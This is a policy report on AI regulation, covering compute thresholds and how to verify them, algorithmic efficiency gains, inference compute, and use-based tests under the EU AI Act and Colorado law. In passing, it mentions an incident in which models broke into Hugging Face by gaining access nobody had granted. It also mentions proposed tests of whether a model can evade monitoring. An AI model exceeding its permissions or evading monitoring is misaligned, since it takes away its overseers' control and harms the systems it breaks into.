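Even the combined total can be less than the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20 to 76 percent and would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. At the cautious level, a developer whose method saved only 20 percent would have duties for a model that would take 2.5 × 10^24 to train from scratch, a quarter of the usual threshold. The savings figures also come largely from experiments on small, old models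 such as BERT and GPT-2. Until somebody measures the savings on large models, it is worth requiring developers to add up the compute, but not worth lowering the threshold for expanded models.

These repairs cover only training, and computation spent when a model runs needs a different remedy.

### Who can check the figure

People outside an AI company currently mostly cannot verify how much compute it used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU and American regimes relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

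The AI Office can at least ask a provider for compute estimates from both methods and the figures behind them. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of false reporting. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a gap of that size proves nothing. A company that invented consistent figures for both methods would pass this check. The Office could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That would be a reason to investigate but not proof of false reporting, because an efficient training method could have the same effect.

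Cloud companies offer a more independent check. They already record which chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates such records as usable now. Multiplying chip time by peak speed gives an upper limit on the compute in the customer's training runs. The records do not cover developers that own their data centres, and a customer can split its work among several cloud companies. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need foreign cooperation. Software that detects AI training from power use and network traffic has been 95 percent accurate with cooperative users, but researchers have not systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work.

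Finding an undeclared training run is harder than checking a declared one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator proves what all its workloads were and shows that they add up to the centre's full capacity. The 16,000 chips in the example would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation. An inspector would have to account for more than 95 percent of that to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a small share of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error. As data centres grow, a run of 10^25 FLOP becomes a smaller share of their compute.

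Meters built into the chips would be more precise. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips. For the next few years, employees who know the real figures may be the best safeguard against deliberate fraud, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them.

Estimates accurate to within about a factor of two are enough to distinguish a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP from one below the 10^25 threshold, but not to determine which side of it DeepSeek-V4-Pro is on. A regulator could therefore require every developer above half the threshold to file its calculation, with both estimates and the underlying records. A developer at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would have some extra paperwork but no safety duties, and the regulator would know which figures to check first.

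## Keeping the compute line meaningful as algorithms improve

Even an exact count of training compute tells a regulator less each year, because developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. They find better network designs, training methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho expresses a gain in efficiency as if it were extra compute:

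effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If methods have become eight times as efficient in two years, the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro are equivalent to about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the old efficiency. By that measure, a model just under the European threshold comes close to the American one.

### How quickly a fixed threshold decays

Suppose that a certain capability takes C operations to train today, and that the compute needed for it halves every h months. After t months it takes:

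C × 2^(−t/h)

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months (h = 8), it halves three times in two years, so a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would by then miss any developer that reached the capability with up-to-date methods. The two-year figure would be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP if h were 4 months and 2.5 × 10^25 if it were 12.

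If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every h months, it falls tenfold in about 3.3 × h months. That is about 27 months if h is 8, 13 if h is 4, and 40 if h is 12.

### How researchers estimate the halving time

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected over 200 measurements of how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and other standard collections. They then fitted a scaling law with an extra term that makes each parameter and each word of data count for more every year, and calculated the halving time from the size of that term. Their median estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months.

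The study covers only the main training run and ignores later improvements. It also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any year, which Ho now calls clearly false. He accepts that correcting this could cut the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a broader measure of capability, placing 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To separate efficiency from size, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods at several sizes, so the differences show what compute alone adds. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). At fixed compute, frontier models gained 0.297 points a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor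 of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

That result depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. Using a single Llama generation gives a factor of 4 in one case and 20 in another, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The study also left out distilled models, so it may overstate how much compute a follower needs to copy a leader.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. For each level of capability, it fits a trend to the successive models that reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute required falls 16-fold a year in the median trend and 60-fold in an average weighted by the author's judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result, because the next model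 to match a wasteful one will seem to show a large gain in efficiency.

The commenter is probably right about the algorithms. But a regulator also needs to know how soon a developer using less compute than the threshold can match a model above it, and that happens sooner if the earlier model was trained inefficiently. The catch-up rate is therefore relevant to a compute test, though a handful of unusual models is weak evidence for a figure as high as 60.

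These estimates all rely on models that companies happened to release. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

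The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to the transformers that companies use today. It cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 for an easy target and 29 for a harder one that took more compute to reach, so its benefit grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an algorithm that gives a twofold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold gain at 10^25.

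Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved 3,360-fold over eleven years, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data, both of which depend on scale for their benefits, account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, past progress came largely from a few rare discoveries that became more useful as companies spent more on compute, and a legislature cannot assume that it can predict when the next one will come. Developers with small budgets also gained much less than the usual figures imply.

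But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. They also stopped at 2023 and did not test better data or reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. For current models, 2.1 is more likely too low than too high.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is that algorithms improve about tenfold a year when later training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He thinks better data may explain most of the improvement. The table's last column starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP.

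| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | h in months | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | None | 11.2 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× | 8 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | 3.6 | 10^24 |
| MIRI, median line | 16× | 2–200× (for its forecast of 20×) | 3 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

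The rate also differs between capabilities. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates it at roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on general tests of language and knowledge, and more than 10 times a year in mathematics and coding. A threshold meant to catch models that can break into computers may therefore become outdated faster than one meant to catch models with broad knowledge.

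### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. He also credited many recent gains to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the news.

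In early 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nearly two years later, most new Claude models were still under the threshold.

The disclosure is the best evidence so far that a 10^26 FLOP threshold misses important models. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under California's SB 53, but it could release most of this year's models without the transparency report that the law requires for larger ones. The disclosure also weakens David Sacks's claim that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, at least for Anthropic.

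McCandlish did not say which models fell below the threshold or by how much. In the same forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several Opus models are below it and that the larger Fable and Mythos models are above it. If so, 10^26 still covers Anthropic's best models but not the next tier. It also matters whether Anthropic distilled the smaller models from larger ones, since the larger model's training compute would not normally count toward the smaller model's total.

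The disclosure also does not show that a small company could do the same. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so he said a lower threshold might affect it more than most. He also argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That claim is harder to assess, because OpenAI's models caused the incident and McCandlish says Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

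The user backslashN called the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large training runs. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If a model of concern took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods cut that by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, which inspectors could look for. His figures are guesses, but the distinction he draws is correct. Anthropic has shown that good models can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but not that the most dangerous ones can.

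### Compute spent when a model runs

A model also uses compute each time it answers a question, a process called inference. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

Now suppose a user has the model reason for 50,000 tokens, repeats this 100 times and keeps the best result. That takes 10^18 FLOP, 5,000 times as much. The model may now solve a problem that it almost always fails in one attempt, if the user can recognise a correct solution, for example by running the code. The model's weights and training compute have not changed. Ten million such questions would use 10^25 FLOP, which equals the European threshold for training compute.

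Users can make a model more capable by connecting it to tools and a lasting memory and letting it work in a loop. Ansari finds that the EU's Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice impose no duties on inference. A training threshold could not easily cover inference, because the customer often decides how much compute to use for it, long after the developer has finished counting training compute.

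If h is 8 months, the tenfold gain from reasoning models equals more than two years of ordinary progress. Part of that gain comes from extra training, which counts toward the compute line. The rest appears only when someone pays for longer answers. That cost gives some protection against attackers with little money, but the protection weakens as computation gets cheaper.

Regulators could respond by testing each model with tools and a large reasoning budget before deciding which duties apply. Cloud companies could also watch for unusual patterns of use. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings also rest on evidence from commercial providers, so they are less informative about downloaded models running on private machines.

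### Lowering the threshold or raising it

A legislature has to lower the threshold as efficiency improves if it wants to keep a given capability in scope, but raise it as the leading developers train larger models if it wants to cover only them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Starting from 10^26 and with h = 8, the threshold for a fixed capability would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years, while the threshold for the leading developers would rise to 2.5 × 10^27, 200 times as high.

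Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a good reason to lower the threshold, but they also see good reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size pose little danger, society may get better at defending itself, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies into scope.

The two main American proposals each provide for moving the compute threshold in one direction. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce increase the threshold by rule to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The summary mentions no power to lower it. Without that power, an Under Secretary who saw evidence that a dangerous capability was possible with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

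Anthropic would instead lower the threshold. IT之家 reports that the company regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^26 FLOP 22 months before the disclosure. With an h of 8 months, matching that model would now take about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so Anthropic's threshold would still just cover the new model. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, it would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

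A single reduction therefore extends the threshold's useful life by between one and three years. It also brings in more developers, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 has about three times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26. A power to move the threshold only upwards is harder to defend, because it makes sense only if the main future error will be covering too much, and the disclosure suggests the error will be covering too little. The bill would be better if it replaced "increase" with "adjust" and required the official to publish the evidence for any change.

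### Schedules, reviews and capability tests

A statute could contain the decay formula itself, so that the threshold falls automatically. Developers could then calculate the threshold for any future date, and lobbyists could not delay the change. But an error in the assumed rate of decay would compound. If the law assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, and it actually halves every 3.6, the threshold would be over 12 times too high after two years and over 150 times too high after four.

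A schedule can also keep lowering the threshold for too long. With an h of 8, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 10^23, the level the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, in under seven years. An automatic schedule would need a floor and a date on which it lapses unless the legislature renews it.

Agency review can take account of new evidence. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when technical developments such as better algorithms make this necessary, without specifying whether to raise or lower it. But reviews take time, and during an 18-month review the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold if the halving time h is 8 months, and about thirtyfold at Ho's rate. The FRONTIER Act would set 180-day deadlines for three other sets of rules, but its summary mentions none for reviewing the thresholds.

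Agencies could start a review sooner if they had an alarm for faster AI progress. In simulations, the method in a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. An alarm that unreliable should not change the law by itself, but the agency could be required to start a review when it goes off.

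The third option is to measure capability directly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt shared limits based on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls pretraining loss a good candidate for one such measure. Loss reflects both compute and efficiency, so a regulator using it would not have to guess h.

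Loss can also reveal changes that a schedule would miss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that finished models' measured capabilities did not accelerate as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

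*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's reply. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to Radar Digital, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might bring its own safety risks. He would combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

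Tests of finished models most closely measure what the law is meant to address, but they come last. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as the first filter and tests to decide the later duties. This arrangement would also limit the damage from an error in h. An agency could review the compute threshold every year, raise or lower it, and set it on the low side, because a threshold that was somewhat too low would only require a harmless developer to file a notice and run a few tests.

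### What the use test still catches

Better algorithms do not weaken the use test. If the software firm replaces the model in its hiring tool with one trained with a tenth of the compute, the tool still ranks job applicants, so the duties stay the same. The test also covers inference without a special rule, because assessors examine the tool as customers run it, including any extra reasoning and connected databases.

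The effect of algorithmic progress depends on how the law combines the compute and use tests. Suppose a company sells a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for medical diagnosis, and two years later a rival sells an equally capable one trained with 2.5 × 10^25. If the law applies only to models that meet both tests, and the compute threshold is 10^26, the rival has no duties under it, even though its model is used for medical diagnosis. Under a tiered rule, the duties for medical systems still apply, and only the developer's duties to evaluate and secure the model disappear. The seller of the diagnostic product then needs a right to information from the developer that does not depend on compute, like the one in Article 25 of the EU AI Act.

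Even if the US federal threshold became obsolete, the state rules on AI use that the FRONTIER Act would leave in place would still work. They would probably apply to more tools, because cheaper models let more employers, lenders and clinics build their own, and each of these could fall under a listed use.

The use test cannot catch every model that an outdated compute threshold misses, because general assistants and models kept in the lab have no listed use.

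## Defining the uses and settings that trigger duties

Drafters can write a use test as a list of uses, or they can define a use by the kind of decision a system affects, the number of people it reaches, or what it has permission to do. They also have to settle who decides what a system is for.

### Four ways to describe a use

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists eight broad areas, but a system is high-risk only if its purpose matches a specific use within one of them, such as "the recruitment or selection of natural persons". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, although the Commission can add to it without a new statute.

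A list of regulated uses can miss systems closely related to the ones it names. The credit entry covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. Under the draft guidelines, it does not cover a separate system that only sets the interest rate, even if that system uses the score. A bank's pricing tool could offer a borrower a loan at 40 percent interest, which she cannot afford, without triggering high-risk duties.

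Colorado's new AI law defines the uses it covers by the decisions they influence. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", which is one that affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. Setting a price that effectively denies access can also be a consequential decision, so the 40 percent loan would probably count.

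This test still lists domains, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that legal services are not among them. It also covers only technology that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals. An AI system that runs the pumps at a waterworks could cut off a town's water supply without making any such decision.

Reach is a minor factor in current law. South Korea counts daily users to decide which foreign companies need a local representative. The European Union made the Commission the supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms because of their "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms", without changing the systems' duties. A test that attached duties above 10 million users would cover the hypothetical model B, which millions of people use but meets neither a compute test nor a use test. It would miss a triage tool in a single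 hospital. Drafters would also have to count the people affected as well as users, since a landlord's screening tool may have one user and several hundred applicants.

A permission test would be based on what a system can do without a person's approval, such as spend money, sign contracts or operate machinery. The closest wording in the EU's 2026 amendments treats systems as safety components if they are systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". That wording depends on the effect of a failure, and the system must still belong to a regulated product or to critical infrastructure. A full permission test would cover a system that runs a waterworks but miss a hiring tool, because the tool only produces a list.

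| System | EU list | Colorado's decision test | More than 10 million users | Can act without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Covered | Covered | No | No |
| Tool that only sets loan prices | No | Covered if the price effectively denies the loan | No | No |
| Pump controller at a waterworks | Covered if it is a safety component | No | No | Covered |
| Photo filter with 60 million users | No | No | Covered | No |
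| Agent that can spend from a company's bank account | No | No | No | Covered |

Of the four tests, a decision test works best for harm to individuals, because it depends on what happens to them rather than on the product's name. A permission test suits equipment and accounts. Reach alone is a poor measure of danger, as the photo filter shows, and would work better as an addition to a compute test.

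### Who says what a system is for

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider must classify the system before selling it, so everyone knows by then which duties apply. But the evidence for the intended purpose is the instructions, sales materials and technical documents written by the provider, the same company that would bear the duties.

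The European Commission tries to limit this advantage in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a general system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote those uses. For example, a system would be high-risk if the company's terms forbade tenant screening but its advertisement showed a landlord using the system to sort applications. If all the company's materials clearly excluded such uses, the system would apparently not be high-risk, even if many customers ignored the exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the approach authorities will take.

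In Colorado, a deployer's duties depend on what it actually does with the technology, while a developer's depend mainly on how it marketed, configured or licensed the technology. A misleading label might therefore shield the developer from some duties, but it should not change what the deployer owes.

One exclusion in the Colorado law weakens this arrangement. It exempts chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations, as long as an acceptable use policy bans their use in consequential decisions and they are not "intended by a person" for such decisions. If "a person" includes the chatbot maker's customer, a landlord who ranks tenants with a chatbot loses the exclusion. If it means only the maker, a sentence in the maker's policy could exempt the landlord too. The legislature could prevent the second reading by adding "including the deployer".

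The European Union used stronger drafting for its new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and also systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Under a use test written this way, a provider would have to make the system refuse requests for such images, because a disclaimer alone would not be enough.

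This wording would be too broad for the full set of high-risk duties. A capable chatbot could foreseeably be used for most of what Annex III lists, so its provider would have to complete a conformity assessment or block all of those uses. A block that stopped landlords from ranking tenants might also stop tenants from getting help with their applications. The wording would suit a lighter duty, such as supplying documentation to a customer who has used the system for a high-risk purpose. Providers can currently avoid that duty by clearly ruling out such uses.

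### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

To keep the EU's list from covering trivial tools, Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives in full, exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions, which the Commission's draft guidelines illustrate with examples like these.

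| Condition | Exempt | Still high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as useful or less useful |
| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Comparing hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
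| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Answering legal questions about a particular applicant's case |

Some exemptions depend on how carefully people work. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. But if the summary leaves out a diagnosis and the official never opens the report, the tool has changed the outcome. The provider can require officials, in its instructions, to check the reports, but it cannot see whether they do.

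The recruiter example stays high-risk because it involves profiling, which rules out the exemption under all four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or finances. Scoring job applicants is profiling, so a hiring tool that does this cannot use the exemption, however narrow its task. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Profiling also does not add new uses to the list, so a system that profiles a shop's customers to recommend shoes remains outside it.

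A human signature should not change the result either. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them, and a manager spends five minutes on the top ten before signing the shortlist. Nobody has read the other 290 applications, yet a law limited to fully automated decisions would miss this case. The Commission's draft avoids this problem because human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring someone's approval.

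Colorado reaches the same result with a test of whether the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the decision, for example by ranking people. The law also defines "meaningful human review", which requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to overrule the system, considers the primary evidence and does not simply default to the output. A rejected applicant can ask for this review where it is commercially reasonable, but offering it does not take the system out of the law's scope.

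Vendors could still try to avoid the duties by redesigning the product. They could split the ranking among several programs that each do only a small procedural task, but the Commission would assess the programs together if their combined output influences the decision. It applies the same rule to linked actions by AI agents. Vendors could also replace scores with summaries that put an applicant's faults first. Colorado excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, even if the summary influences the decision. Requiring that the summary not influence the decision would close this gap.

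### How companies classify their own systems

The provider decides for itself whether Article 6(3) applies. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the 2026 amendments simplified but kept. National authorities can ask for the reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

There is little direct evidence on how honestly companies will assess themselves. The high-risk rules for Annex III start in December 2027, so there are no compulsory registrations to study yet, and the draft guidelines give no figures. Providers have an incentive to assess themselves generously, because an exemption frees them from the high-risk duties. It also frees their customers, who therefore have little reason to challenge it.

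Authorities could get evidence at little expense by checking a random sample of registered exemptions each year. If one exemption in ten were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain about five wrong ones and have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one. But the sample would miss providers that say their systems have no listed purpose, because they do not have to register. That makes such a disclaimer harder to police than a claim under Article 6(3). An authority would have to find those systems through complaints or by comparing products' advertising with the database.

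### A general-purpose agent that ranks tenants

An AI agent carries out tasks through other software, such as email or a browser. Suppose the owner of a small letting business buys a general-purpose agent in 2028 to handle invoices and appointments. She never chooses a sector for it. A few months later, she asks it to find a good tenant for a flat with 60 applicants. The agent reads their emails, payslips and rent records and sends her a ranking she didn't ask for.

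In the EU, her position depends first on whether ranking tenants is a listed use. Annex III has no separate entry for tenancies, but the European Commission counts housing as an essential service and defines creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to pay. Annex III therefore probably covers a ranking based on payslips and rent records, but probably not one based on references about noise and pets, even though rejected applicants lose the flat either way.

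If the use is covered, responsibility depends on how the maker described the agent. If the maker sold it as suitable for anything, the agent was high-risk from the day it went on sale, and the maker is the provider while the owner is only the deployer. If the maker consistently excluded high-risk uses, the owner becomes the provider by changing the agent's purpose, as the supermarket chain did when it screened applicants with a chatbot. She would then need a conformity assessment before using the ranking.

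Article 25 does not settle whether one vague request is enough to change a system's purpose, or whether the user must first set the agent up for the job. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the think tank CERRE, describes the EU's guidelines on these responsibilities as still in development.

The answer is simpler under Colorado's law, because residential leases are on its list and the agent's ranking affects who gets the flat. Unless the chatbot exclusion applies, the owner is a deployer from the first ranking, whatever she asked the agent to do. She must notify applicants beforehand and, within 30 days of the decision, explain the agent's role to the 59 she rejects. They can then ask to correct their data and have a person review the decision. She must also keep records for three years. She has no developer's duties, because she uses the agent only in her own business.

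A small landlord can carry out these duties, but she can't carry out a conformity assessment for an agent somebody else built. The EU would do better to give her a deployer's duties from the first time she uses the agent to rank tenants, and leave the product duties with the maker. The maker should owe those duties once it promotes this use or can see from its own records that customers regularly use the agent this way. Colorado requires documentation from a developer that learns of such decisions, but only if they are consistent with the uses the developer intended and agreed to. A maker that forbids tenant ranking can therefore know that customers do it and still have no documentation duties.

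A test based on the agent's permissions could apply earlier than either law. The maker knows when the owner connects the agent to her email and bank account, even if it does not know that she rents out flats. Lawmakers could require logs and spending limits at that point, then add the housing duties when the agent first ranks a rental applicant.

### Models used only inside the lab

A model that its developer is still testing has no customers in a listed sector, is not used to make decisions about consumers and has few users. (A laboratory that screens its own job applicants with the model counts as an ordinary employer.) The Hugging Face incident began while a developer was testing a model. Only the permission test fits this stage, because a model inside a lab may be able to run code, use the internet or change how its successor is trained.

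Proposals to cover internal use mostly rely on regular reports. Anthropic would require a risk report at least every six months on all models a developer offers to outsiders, plus any "substantially riskier" models it uses internally. An independent evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models. The reports would have to cover four risks, including automated research and development, which a developer can carry out without customers. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report on internal use, and the state's November review would add independent testing during development.

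Anthropic's proposal lets the developer judge which internal models are substantially riskier. A company could also use such a model for almost six months before mentioning it in a report, because the proposal requires a system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) only when the model is generally released. A trigger based on permissions would apply sooner. It could require a developer to give notice before first letting a model above the compute threshold use the internet, or alter the company's own systems, without a person approving each action.

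Even that would not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face, since they gained access that nobody had given them. For tests of dangerous abilities, the trigger would have to be the test itself, especially when the developer has weakened the model's safeguards.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for forbidden uses and close accounts, but DeepSeek cannot do this once somebody has downloaded its weights. Safeguards trained into the model help only partly because, as Ansari finds, users can remove them with further training.

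Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act itself does not say who is responsible when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The Commission's one-third rule addresses this for duties attached to the model. Duties attached to the use are easier to assign. A firm that turns DeepSeek's weights into a tenant-screening product is the provider of that product, even if it did no further training.

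Colorado excuses a component's maker if the component ends up in a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". This is fair to DeepSeek, which has no way to find out, but too generous to a company that hosts its own model, because it rewards the company for not checking. A better standard would cover what the maker knew or could have learned from records it already keeps.

The makers of downloadable models can still test a model before release and publish a document with the results, its known weaknesses and the uses it is unsuitable for. The EU could accept that document in place of the written agreement that Article 25 requires. Duties that depend on the particular use would fall to the firm that builds a product with the model and the landlord or employer who uses that product.

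This works for businesses that try to obey the law, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads a model to write malware and will never register a use or send anyone a notice. A regulator that wants the model's maker to reduce that danger has to act before the weights are public. At that point a compute test can apply, but there is not yet any use to regulate.

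## Predicting and measuring bunching below a cutoff

A compute test that applies before training also gives developers time to plan around it. A company that intends to train a model slightly above the threshold can instead train slightly below it and avoid the obligations it triggers. If enough companies do this, their models will cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching.

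### Why a notch attracts firms

A notch is a cutoff at which the whole cost of a duty applies at once, whereas at a kink the cost only starts to rise. Suppose an income tax takes 5 percent of incomes up to 100,000 rupees, and 6 percent of the *whole* income above that. Someone who earns 100,000 rupees keeps 95,000, but someone who earns 100,500 keeps only 94,470. Anyone with an income between 100,000 and about 101,060 would take home more by earning exactly 100,000. If the 6 percent applied only to the part above 100,000, the cutoff would be a kink, and earning more would always increase take-home income.

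Most compute thresholds in AI laws are notches. In the European Union, for example, all the systemic-risk duties normally start to apply together when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

### How far a developer would shrink a training run

Suppose a developer would earn the most by training a model with x FLOP, and the legal line is at T, somewhat below x. Near the best size, a small cut in compute barely affects profit, because the savings on chips almost make up for the lost ability. Deeper cuts cost more and more. The simplest formula with this shape is:

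loss from stopping at T ≈ ½ × k × (ln(x/T))²

The natural logarithm, ln, measures the cut in proportional terms, and k is a dollar amount that sets how steeply profit falls. The developer stops at T if this loss is smaller than C, the cost of complying, which includes staff time, audits, delays and any secrets it would have to reveal. Rearranging gives the largest planned run that the line holds back:

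x = T × e^√(2C/k)

If k is $200 million and C is $10 million, the square root is 0.316, and developers will shrink runs planned at between T and about 1.37T to stay below the cutoff. If C is only $1 million, the upper end of that range falls to about 1.11T. These dollar figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either k or C for AI developers.

| Planned run | Loss from stopping at T | If complying costs $10 million | If complying costs $1 million |
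|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05T | $0.2 million | Stops at T | Stops at T |
| 1.2T | $3.3 million | Stops at T | Trains in full |
| 1.5T | $16.4 million | Trains in full | Trains in full |
| 2T | $48 million | Trains in full | Trains in full |

The range grows with the square root of the compliance cost, so making compliance ten times cheaper shortens it by only about two thirds. Even a light duty will therefore lead a few developers who were going to train just above the cutoff to stay below it.

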